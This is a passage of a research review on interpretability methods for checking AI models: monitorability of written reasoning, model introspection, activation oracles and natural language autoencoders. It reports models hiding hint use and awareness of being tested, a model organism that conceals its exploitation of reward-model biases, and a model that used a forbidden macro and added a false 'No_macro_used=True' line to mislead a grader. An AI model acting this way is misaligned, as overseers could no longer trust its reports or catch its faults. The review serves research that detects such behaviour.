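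METR found only three runs in which the text plausibly failed this standard, out of 21,272 with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning. It also asked another model, which had not seen the clue, to judge from the reasoning whether the first model had used one. This detector identified 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue, and it did almost as well when the clues were trivial. It correctly found no clue use in 96.2 percent of the runs without a clue.

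These results are strong, but the models usually ignored the clues, so METR used an unnatural prompt to make them use the clues reliably. METR acknowledges that this prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often. The detector also wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the runs without a clue, so its false alarms would outnumber the real cases if the behaviour were rare.

The argument from necessity also has a gap. If a model needs its written reasoning, the text must carry the necessary information, but a reader may not be able to understand it. Monitoring can therefore fail even when the reasoning is necessary, a point Bürger and colleagues make in the title of their paper.

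A bias can also affect necessary reasoning without appearing as a step. *Thought Branches* describes an experiment with 40 questions on which a professor's hint made a model more likely to choose a wrong option. For each question, the researchers took reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it, and copied progressively longer sections into a prompt that contained no hint. As the sections got longer, the model usually became gradually more likely to choose the hinted option. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second look at an argument, appeared 30 percent less often in the hinted reasoning. A reader who examined each sentence might find nothing wrong, because the hint had influenced which facts the model considered and how often it checked them. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that concepts that contribute to an answer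 do not always appear in the written reasoning, so activations can sometimes reveal what the text omits.

### Where monitorability stands

Monitorability is how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect the behaviour they are looking for. It differs from faithfulness because a monitor doesn't need a complete account. The false story about a dream is unfaithful, but a monitor can still tell from it that the model used a clue. Reasoning may also be hard to monitor even when every statement in it is accurate, if it leaves out the one factor that matters.

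METR's results show that monitorability was high for three models from 2025 on one kind of task, but not that it will stay high as training methods change and models can do more without writing anything down. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. So an investigator can't assume that a detection rate measured on an older model applies to a newer one. Before relying on the absence of a suspicious sentence, she should use matched prompts to produce the behaviour in the model she is studying, and measure how often a reader who sees only the reasoning detects it.

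## Asking the model about itself

When a model's written reasoning doesn't mention an expert's hint, an investigator can still ask, "Did the expert's opinion affect your answer?" People usually learn one another's reasons this way, and asking takes almost no effort. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues point out in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) that a direct question tests what a model is able to report, whereas studies of written reasoning test what it mentions unprompted.

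A model's answer about itself counts as introspection only if it is accurate because it depends on the internal state it describes. Models can also give accurate answers for other reasons.

### True answers without introspection

A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it may say so only because it learned to in training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as an example of an accurate self-report that does not come from the model inspecting itself.

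A model can also infer its state from the text of the conversation. In 2025 Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could identify its own temperature setting after writing a sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up test by Song and colleagues. The model generally reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature when it asked for a "factual" one, whatever the real setting. Another model given the same prompt and sentence could estimate the temperature just as well.

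General knowledge is a third source for a model's reports about itself. A model's report that it values natural light in a flat may be based on what most people value. The report will be accurate if the model's choices follow the same preferences.

Training can also teach a model both to behave in a certain way and to describe itself that way. Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking, though no example contained that description. Plunkett and colleagues note that the training may have taught the models both the behaviour and the description.

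Some self-reports are plausible but false. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added two numbers, it described the school method of carrying the one. Its attribution graph showed that it had instead worked out the rough size of the sum and its last digit separately.

### What a report has to satisfy

Lindsey proposes four criteria for introspective awareness.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
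|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | Claude's account of its addition |
| Grounding | If the state had been different, the description would have been too | "I am a transformer", learned in training |
| Internality | The state influences the report without passing through text the model has already written | A model notices from its earlier replies that someone has manipulated it |
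| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state before or while reporting it | An urge to say "love" completes the sentence "I am thinking about…" |

The last criterion is the hardest to test. In Lindsey's example, an experimenter stimulates neurons that make the model say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model will correctly answer "love", but it may not have registered anything about its own state before saying the word.

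Other researchers say introspection requires privileged access, meaning that the model can report something about itself that an outside observer with the same information cannot. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) counts a fact as introspective only if a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, would not report it.

A report can meet one standard and not the other. Suppose a model consults some internal state and correctly reports that it tends to follow experts. The report is grounded, but it gives the investigator nothing she couldn't get elsewhere if anyone who had read a few of the model's answers could say the same. Another model might predict its own answer to a question better than any outsider could, by silently working out the answer and then describing it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) accepts that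 this would be privileged access, but also requires the model to represent something about its own states. The paper compares this to a program that can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory as well as use them.

### Predicting its own answers

Binder and colleagues tested privileged access by training two models to predict the behaviour of one of them. A typical question was what the second character of that model's output would be if it were asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The models had to answer without written reasoning, and they were tested on kinds of task they had not been trained on.

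Before this training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Afterwards, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, was correct 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4 percent accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6 percent. Training on more examples barely improved one model's predictions of the other, which levelled off at about 35 percent accuracy.

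In a further experiment, the researchers finetuned the trained GPT-4o on 1,000 responses from Claude, none of which involved self-prediction, to change its behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent. This is evidence that the predictions depended on the model's current state and not on memorised facts.

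*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), by Song and colleagues, argues that an advantage in self-prediction may reflect differences between the two models, such as their training data. Binder and colleagues ran the comparison in both directions, so the advantage can't come from one model being the better predictor overall. But a model may still find it easier to predict models that work like itself. The fairest comparison would therefore use a predictor closely related to the model under study. Song and colleagues also found that some smaller models failed to introspect about their own linguistic knowledge.

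The ability was limited even in the successful experiments. The models could not predict the sentiment of a film review or the name of the main character in a story they would write, perhaps because they cannot work out a long text without writing it. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked, "Are you sure?", a question similar to the one about the expert's hint. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 percent.

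### Reporting the weights behind a decision

Predicting an answer is not the same as knowing the reasons for it. Plunkett and colleagues tested knowledge of reasons by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, such as a Macbeth who is buying a flat, and gave each one five random weights between −100 and 100 for features like ceiling height. A character prefers the option with the higher score:

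score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₅*a*₅

Here *a*ᵢ is the option's value on feature *i*, rescaled so that features are comparable, and *w*ᵢ is the character's weight for it. The researchers finetuned the models on 50 choices per character but never showed them the weights. They then used new choices to estimate the weights each model was using. They asked the model to state its weights in separate conversations, so that it could not infer them from the choices it had made.

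| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, before any finetuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The figures are correlations between stated and actual weights. At a correlation of 0.54, the stated weights account for about 29 percent of the variation in the actual ones, and at 0.74 they account for about 55 percent. The further training used half of the characters and the test used the other half, so the models had not simply memorised the answers. The training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had trained into the models, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o.

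These reports are accurate enough to be useful, and the models could not have produced them from common sense because the weights were random. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected, because training them on choices may also have disposed them to state the matching weights.

### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey tested grounding more directly by changing a model's activations and asking whether it noticed. To make a vector for a concept such as "dust", he recorded the activations for "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, added the vector on some trials, and asked whether it detected anything. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection and named the concept before the concept had appeared in its text.

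At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent. Injections did not make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

At rates like these, a report of an injection is much stronger evidence than the lack of one. Suppose half of all trials contain an injection. Even if the false-alarm rate were 3 percent, a report would raise the chance of an injection from 50 to 87 percent. If the model reported nothing, the chance would fall only to about 45 percent.

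The failures also show that a state can affect the text without the model reporting it. When Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Successful reports often included details that Lindsey could not verify, such as the claim that a thought felt unusually intense.

In another experiment, Lindsey did not mention injections to the model. He inserted an irrelevant word, "bread", as the model's own reply and then asked about it. The model normally called the word an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its account of what it had meant to say therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, but an experimenter could make that account false by altering them.

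### Whether detection is introspection

In 2026 several groups repeated the injection experiment on open models and disagreed about what it showed. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two very large models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54 percent of its coherent responses, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14 percent. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple".

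The model's wrong guesses did not resemble the injected concepts, as they should have if it had partial access to the content. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects something unusual and then guesses what it is. They also found that many apparent detections came from a tendency to answer yes. At many layers, the model was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. At one of the better settings, it claimed 29 percent of the time to feel as though it had hands, though it reported injections more often.

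Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found more sensitivity to content. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the early part of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model to pick the concept from a list of nine. The model almost always identified "programming" and usually "death", but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injected concept also makes related words more likely, so a model can pick it from a list without detecting the injection.

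Their most useful result for an investigator is that the model's answer depends heavily on how the question is asked. With a plain question, an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. When the prompt included a document about how introspection might work, an injection raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 percent. The same document lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75 to 38 percent, which is worse than guessing. The signal was much stronger in Qwen's middle layers than in its answers, so a denial may be due more to the last few layers than to a lack of information.

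Singh and colleagues question what the models detect in Lindsey's experiment, where "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two, they added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported injections on these trials too. When asked to choose between a manipulated prompt, a manipulated activation and neither, the models couldn't reliably tell the two manipulations apart. The experiment did not include Claude, which might do better, but it shows that a model could succeed in the original test by being sensitive to anything odd.

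In some studies, models learn from examples to predict labels computed from their own activations. On re-examination, simple classifiers that received only the input words, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the models, so the task did not require access to internal states.

Aoki and colleagues make the same criticism of claims that models can control their activations. Lindsey found that when he told a model to think about aquariums while copying a sentence, its activations moved toward that concept, but the instruction contains the word "aquariums". Aoki and colleagues instead had models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score computed from their activations, without telling the models what the score measured. The effects were small and inconsistent across models and datasets.

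### From an internal change to a report

Mechanistic work from September and October 2026 examines how such reports arise. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a text and had the model name the position or answer "none". They read the answer from the scores for the first output token, so the model had no text of its own to reread. On average, three small models found the right position in 44 to 66 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the positions. These figures are for concepts the researchers selected because the models located them well. False alarm rates varied greatly. When the positions were labelled with digits in random order, Llama-3.1-8B named a position in 87 percent of trials with no injection.

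Zou and colleagues copied the outputs of attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) between runs and found two groups with different functions. "Gate heads" in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which position it named. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at another, the model usually named the second position.

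Zou and colleagues reply to Singh and colleagues that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection, as long as the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it in the right way. This part of the dispute is about how to define introspection. The practical point for investigators is that a model may be able to report where its activations changed but not describe the change or its source.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on decision weights with open models and tracked the results during training. After 1,000 training steps, a 32-billion-parameter model's choices matched the intended weights well (0.82), but its reports barely matched its choices (0.25). After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although no training example contained a report. The preferences also depended on layers five or six positions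 earlier than they had at 1,000 steps. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for later layers to put it into words. In support of this, a 14-billion-parameter model reported its preferences much more accurately when training was limited to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

They also measured which parts of a model mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the overlap averaged 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 models with inaccurate ones. A test like this could eventually help check reports that nobody can compare with behaviour. But so far, all the models with accurate reports were built on the later copy and all those with inaccurate reports on the earlier one, so the measure may partly reflect how long the models had trained.

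A July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues examines which representations a model can put into words. It borrows the idea of a "global workspace" from a theory of consciousness, in which people can report information that the brain has made available to many processes at once. If a model can't report some of its representations, even a sincere denial that it has a particular state is weak evidence that the state is absent.

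### The comparison with people

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by inferring a plausible cause rather than observing the real one. In one of their studies, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the rightmost pair. None mentioned its position when explaining their choice.

Lederman and Mahowald see the same pattern in their results, where the model detects that something has happened but invents an account of what it was. Claude's description of how it adds also fits, since it gave the explanation a reasonable person would expect. But people can sometimes describe their own decisions accurately. Plunkett and colleagues cite a study in which people's stated decision weights correlated with their actual ones at about 0.80, close to the figure for the trained models.

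The parallel with people is weaker when it comes to why the mistakes happen. Someone who guesses at her own reasons is applying a theory about human beings to a human being. A model has learned largely the same theory from human writing, but may be applying it to a computation that works quite differently. However, an investigator can restore a model to exactly the same state, ask again, and alter that state, which psychologists cannot do with a person.

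### Explanation by dialogue

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes conversation as a research method. In agentic interpretability, as the paper calls it, the model takes the initiative over many turns, keeps track of what the user understands, and adapts its explanations to help them understand how it works. For example, a chess model stronger than any human could find out which ideas a grandmaster already knows and set puzzles that teach the next one.

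The proposal is mostly a programme for future work. Kim and colleagues accept that a conversation may miss important behaviours and that it suits cooperative models better than deceptive ones. An explanation adapted to the user's expectations may also convince her whether or not it is true. To reduce this risk, they suggest questioning the model while changing its internals, as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery, and checking its account against the effects of those changes.

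### A procedure for using self-reports

Suppose an investigator has used matched prompts to measure how often a model follows experts' hints on 200 questions. She then starts a fresh conversation for each question and asks the model whether it would choose C if an expert favoured that answer. She words this in several ways and includes questions whose answer should be no, such as whether a line about the length of the exam would change the model's choice. If the model says yes to those just as often, or if its answers depend mainly on the wording, she can stop there.

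Next she gives an outside model, preferably a close relative, the same questions, along with examples of the first model's behaviour. If both models predict that behaviour correctly on 75 percent of questions, the self-report may be true, but it isn't evidence of privileged access. Binder and colleagues' result for "Are you sure?" suggests this outcome is quite likely.

Finally, she changes the model's state and asks again. With white-box access, she can add a steering vector that makes the model less deferential. Otherwise, she may be able to finetune it on examples of independent answers that never describe the model's habits. If the model now follows hints on 20 percent of questions instead of 60 but gives the same description of itself, the description did not depend on its current behaviour. If the description changes too, she should check that a random vector of the same size does not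 have the same effect, and that the model isn't just reporting that something feels unusual. A report that fails these tests can still suggest a cause worth testing with matched prompts.

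## Translating internal activity into words

A model may write that an expert's hint didn't affect its answer even though its activations carry information about the hint. Instead of relying on this self-report, an investigator with white-box access can record the activations and give them to a second language model trained to describe activations in words. This second model writes ordinary English about any activation it receives, whereas a probe addresses only one question and someone has to interpret each sparse-autoencoder feature. Some of what the second model writes is false, so the investigator has to decide which parts to believe.

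The two main designs are activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation, and natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced NLAs in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle by finetuning a copy of the model under study, the target. An investigator uses the oracle in four steps:

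1. Run the target on a prompt and record its activations at one layer, for example at three tokens.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each recorded activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?".
3. Run the oracle on this prompt and, after its second layer, add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
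4. Let the oracle write its answer.

If *h* is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and *v* is the recorded one, the addition is:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Dividing *v* by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ‖*h*‖ makes the added vector as long as the one already there. Activations from different layers can differ greatly in length, so this rescaling lets one oracle handle all of them.

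An untrained copy of the target does this badly. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds, all with answers they already knew:

| Source of the activations | Task for the oracle | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation in which the model has instructions, such as to talk like a pirate | "What is the assistant's tone?" | The instructions |
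| A text from a labelled dataset | "Is this statement true?" | The label |
| Any passage of text | Predict up to 20 tokens before or after this point | The passage |

They then asked the oracle questions unlike those in its training. Other researchers had finetuned twenty models that each hinted at one secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle had never received activations from a finetuned model, and the word did not appear in the text. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier white-box method. It also did better than earlier white-box methods on two other kinds of secret. On one of the three kinds, however, it did worse than a black-box method that had the target complete a user's message beginning with words like "The secret is".

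An oracle can also describe what finetuning changed. The investigator runs the original and finetuned models on the same prompt, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and gives the oracle the difference. An oracle used this way identified that a model had learned to give risky financial advice, even though the prompt had nothing to do with money.

### When the oracle reconstructs the text

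An activation carries a good deal of information about the text before it, so an oracle can answer a question by reconstructing that text and drawing the answer from it. Researchers call this text inversion. For example, if the target has just processed an angry complaint, an oracle may correctly answer that the user is upset, but an investigator could have learned this by reading the complaint.

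Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles can do more by teaching several models facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite foods. They then gave each model only the words "My name is" and one of the names, and asked the oracle about that person. The text did not contain the answer, so the oracle could not get it by text inversion. Trained oracles answered about 14 percent of questions correctly for the open models, compared with about 5 percent for untrained copies. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the trained oracle answered 35 percent correctly.

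These scores show that oracles can recover some information that is absent from the text. It is hard to tell from them how much oracles miss, because the activations may not have contained the facts. The finetuned models correctly answered over 80 percent of open questions about the people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, which suggests their knowledge was fragile.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the oracle's training to discourage text inversion. They had a language model split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. On a scale where guessing scores 0, training on such questions raised the oracle's overall score from 0.24 to 0.31. Other changes,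 including supplying activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, raised it to 0.44.

The improved oracle gave more specific answers and invented fewer details, but Bauer and colleagues describe the gain in capability as marginal and report that the oracle still often makes things up. They add that in many cases an investigator would learn just as much by reading the target's written reasoning.

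### Wording, confidence and blind spots

An oracle's answer depends on the question as well as the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings moved scores by about 10 percentage points in either direction. One pair was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?". The second question suggests an answer, which an oracle can repeat without using the activation.

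Some oracles also tend to answer no. On one set of questions about flattery, Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle was right only 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. But comparing the scores it gave to "yes" and "no" ranked pairs of cases correctly 83 percent of the time. The scores contained useful information that the one-word answers did not, so an investigator who can see them should use them. One who can't should include questions whose answer she knows is yes.

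Oracles rarely express doubt, because their training doesn't teach them to. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared ways to measure how far to trust an oracle's answer, using four oracles and the secret-word task. Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal. In one case where the hidden word was "blue", the oracle reported 100 percent confidence in both a correct and an incorrect answer. When the researchers repeated the question twenty times, 75 percent of the samples agreed with the correct answer but only 10 percent with the incorrect one.

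Agreement between repeated answers was the best measure when the oracle wrote freely. If the investigator can list the possible answers in advance, comparing the probabilities that the oracle assigns to each works better. This more than doubled accuracy in the best case, partly because it kept the oracle from assigning probability to generic words like "secret".

Filtering by agreement removes correct answers as well as wrong ones. In a test by Bauer and colleagues, an oracle named the secret word correctly in 46.6 percent of cases. When they kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3 percent of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4 percent of cases still had an answer. Out of 100 cases, an investigator would have about 18 correct answers and one wrong one, instead of about 47 correct and 53 wrong.

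Agreement can't reveal an error that the oracle makes every time. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, describe one such error. They finetuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, and then trained oracles on activations from these copies. One might expect an oracle to become a specialist in the model it trained on, but it became worse at finding that model's secret:

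| Model that supplied the oracle's training activations | How often the oracle named the hidden word |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

A probe could still find the word inside the oracle, so the information had reached the oracle but not its answer. This is possibly because the word left a trace in all the training activations, so it never helped the oracle tell one training example from another. The table covers models that gave hints about their word. With models that refused to discuss it, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

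Before relying on an oracle's failure to find a secret, an investigator should test whether it can find one they have planted. An oracle trained on the original model was both the safest and the simplest choice in this experiment.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and nobody knows the answers to the most interesting questions about a model's activations. An NLA avoids this problem by testing whether an activation can be rebuilt from its description alone. This should be possible if the description captures what is in the activation.

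An NLA consists of two finetuned copies of the target. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of four or five short passages, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call an explanation. The reconstructor, which has only the target's layers up to the one under study, reads the explanation and produces a new activation. If *h* is the original activation, *z* is the explanation and *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction, training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the two:

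loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), the same kind of measure that researchers use to score neuron labels:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced *h̄*, whatever the explanation, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

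The training has two stages. An unmodified copy of the target writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a token, so the researchers begin with a warm start. They give Claude Opus 4.5 many truncated passages and have it describe what a language model might be "thinking about" at each cut-off point. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the activations at those points, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions. The warm start yields an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

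In the second stage, the verbalizer writes its own explanations. In the researchers' procedure for open models, it writes several for each activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to reconstruct activations more accurately from the explanations. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from the style it learned in the warm start. After this stage, the FVE was 0.6 to 0.8 for the NLAs in the study, which covered three Claude models.

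### Why the loss does not require true sentences

The loss compares the original activation with the reconstructed one. It doesn't compare the explanation with the text the target has read or with what the target does next, so a false sentence doesn't worsen the score if it leads the reconstructor to the right activation.

In one case, the target processed a passage about Korean historical records, and the explanation included a false claim that the passage mentioned a chronicle called *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. The name fits the subject, so it could still help the reconstructor produce an activation close to the original. This is confabulation, a fluent description that is false or has no basis in what it is meant to describe.

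The loss doesn't require readable English either. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text even as the FVE rose. The researchers checked whether the later NLAs had developed a private code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

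Training appears to make the explanations more informative. On five tests where the researchers could anticipate what an activation should contain, scores rose with the FVE, although some gains were small (on one test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83 to 86 percent). However, the share of false claims about the input text stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. An FVE of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that 70 percent of the sentences are true.

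### Changing a rhyme and a reward

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested several explanations by other means. In the first test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Earlier work had found that Claude chooses such rhymes in advance. The explanation at the line break, before the model had written anything, repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

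The researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a steering vector. When they added this vector strongly enough to the model's activation at the line break, "rabbit" disappeared from the end of the second line, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. About half the attempts worked. Some of the others produced odd text, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

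This shows that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the model had a plan there, because the edited explanation contained the word "mouse" and the vector may only have made that word more likely.

Another experiment avoids this difficulty. A user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward did appear in its NLA explanations. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation, made a steering vector in the same way, and added it at a single token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. The edit added no reference to odd numbers, so the vector can't have worked just by promoting a word from the edited text.

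Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. A more cautious conclusion is that the activation carried information about the reward, which affected the choice. The behaviour was also fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public service.

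### Tracing a habit to its training data

The most practically useful case involved a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that contained the word "vodka". The word did not seem to be the cause, because the explanations referred to Russian before it appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

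The researchers found the same pattern in five conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language. The explanations mentioned the coming language long before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This suggested that the model was treating the users as non-native English speakers. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

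The data confirmed the idea, and this evidence would have been just as strong if the idea had come from somewhere else. The NLA gave the researchers a lead they might not have thought to pursue. They point out that it is hard to imagine which question they would have asked an oracle to get it.

### Evaluation awareness that the model does not mention

To find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each conversation and generated an explanation for each. The researchers counted a conversation as showing awareness if another model judged that any of its 50 explanations referred to a test.

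Nobody can check this measure against what the model really believed. Instead, the researchers made three changes that should affect such a belief, and checked whether the measure followed:

| Change | Expected effect on measured awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare evaluations with real use | Higher in evaluations | Above 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations and low in real use |
| Steer the model toward or away from "this is a test" | Higher or lower to match | As expected on all six evaluations |
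| Rewrite the prompts to be more realistic | Lower | Lower or unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though some differences were within the noise |

On seven of the ten evaluations with rates above 5 percent, the model never mentioned a test. The individual rates in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) include 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified (a coding benchmark), 16 percent on a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1 percent in ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share.

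The 5 percent threshold is less well supported than the larger rates. The researchers chose it because 2 of 50 internal coding conversations (4 percent) showed signs of awareness, and both were about designing evaluations. With a sample of 50, the true rate could be as high as about 14 percent. Small errors also matter, because a conversation counts as aware if the judge flags just one of its 50 explanations. If the judge wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, about 5 percent of conversations would count as aware. The very low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that such errors are rare, but benchmark content may produce more of them.

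The measure can also miss a model's awareness of being tested. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, it detected less awareness than appeared openly in the model's output. Even explanations for tokens right beside an explicit statement about being tested showed no sign of awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how often a model is aware of being tested.

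### An audit with and without NLAs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to an investigator agent and had it audit the model organism from the 2025 blind audit, a model that exploits the biases of reward models and conceals this. The agent succeeded if it established that the model had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon. It succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with an NLA and no access to the model's training data. According to Anthropic, it succeeded in less than 3 percent without an NLA, even when it had other tools for examining activations.

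In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had features for particular habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. The NLA had not trained on the documents that taught the model about the biases, but it started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained some of that knowledge.

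The improvement is large in relative terms, but the agent still failed at least 85 percent of the time. The researchers chose the layer partly because earlier work had found a relevant feature there. An NLA at a later layer produced text about some of the model's habits but not about the reward-model biases behind them. Somebody auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. When the agent could search the early training data, it found the documents almost at once by searching for "reward model", and the NLA did not help.

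### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that reconstruction tests the wrong thing, because a description can identify an activation well enough for the reconstructor to rebuild it without explaining what the activation does. They compare this to a police line-up, where a witness's description may pick out the right person without establishing what that person did.

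Their example is an activation that occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". Suppose that it really does contribute to softening bad news, and compare three explanations:

| Explanation | What it gets right |
|---|---|
| It occurs with words like "sorry", and the model is deciding to soften bad news | Which activation it is and what it does |
| It occurs with words like "sorry" | Which activation it is |
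| It occurs with words like "sorry", and the model is estimating the reader's social class | Which activation it is, but not what it does |

If the reconstructor uses only the first half of the sentence, the three explanations receive the same score. If the second half changes the reconstruction, the score depends on whether the change brings it closer to the original activation, which a false statement can also do.

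In one case from an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro in a piece of code despite instructions not to, then added a line that read "No_macro_used=True". Explanations of the model's activations described this line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. The macro and the false line are visible in the transcript, but the alarming claim that the model intended to mislead is about what the activation does, and a good reconstruction of the activation doesn't confirm it.

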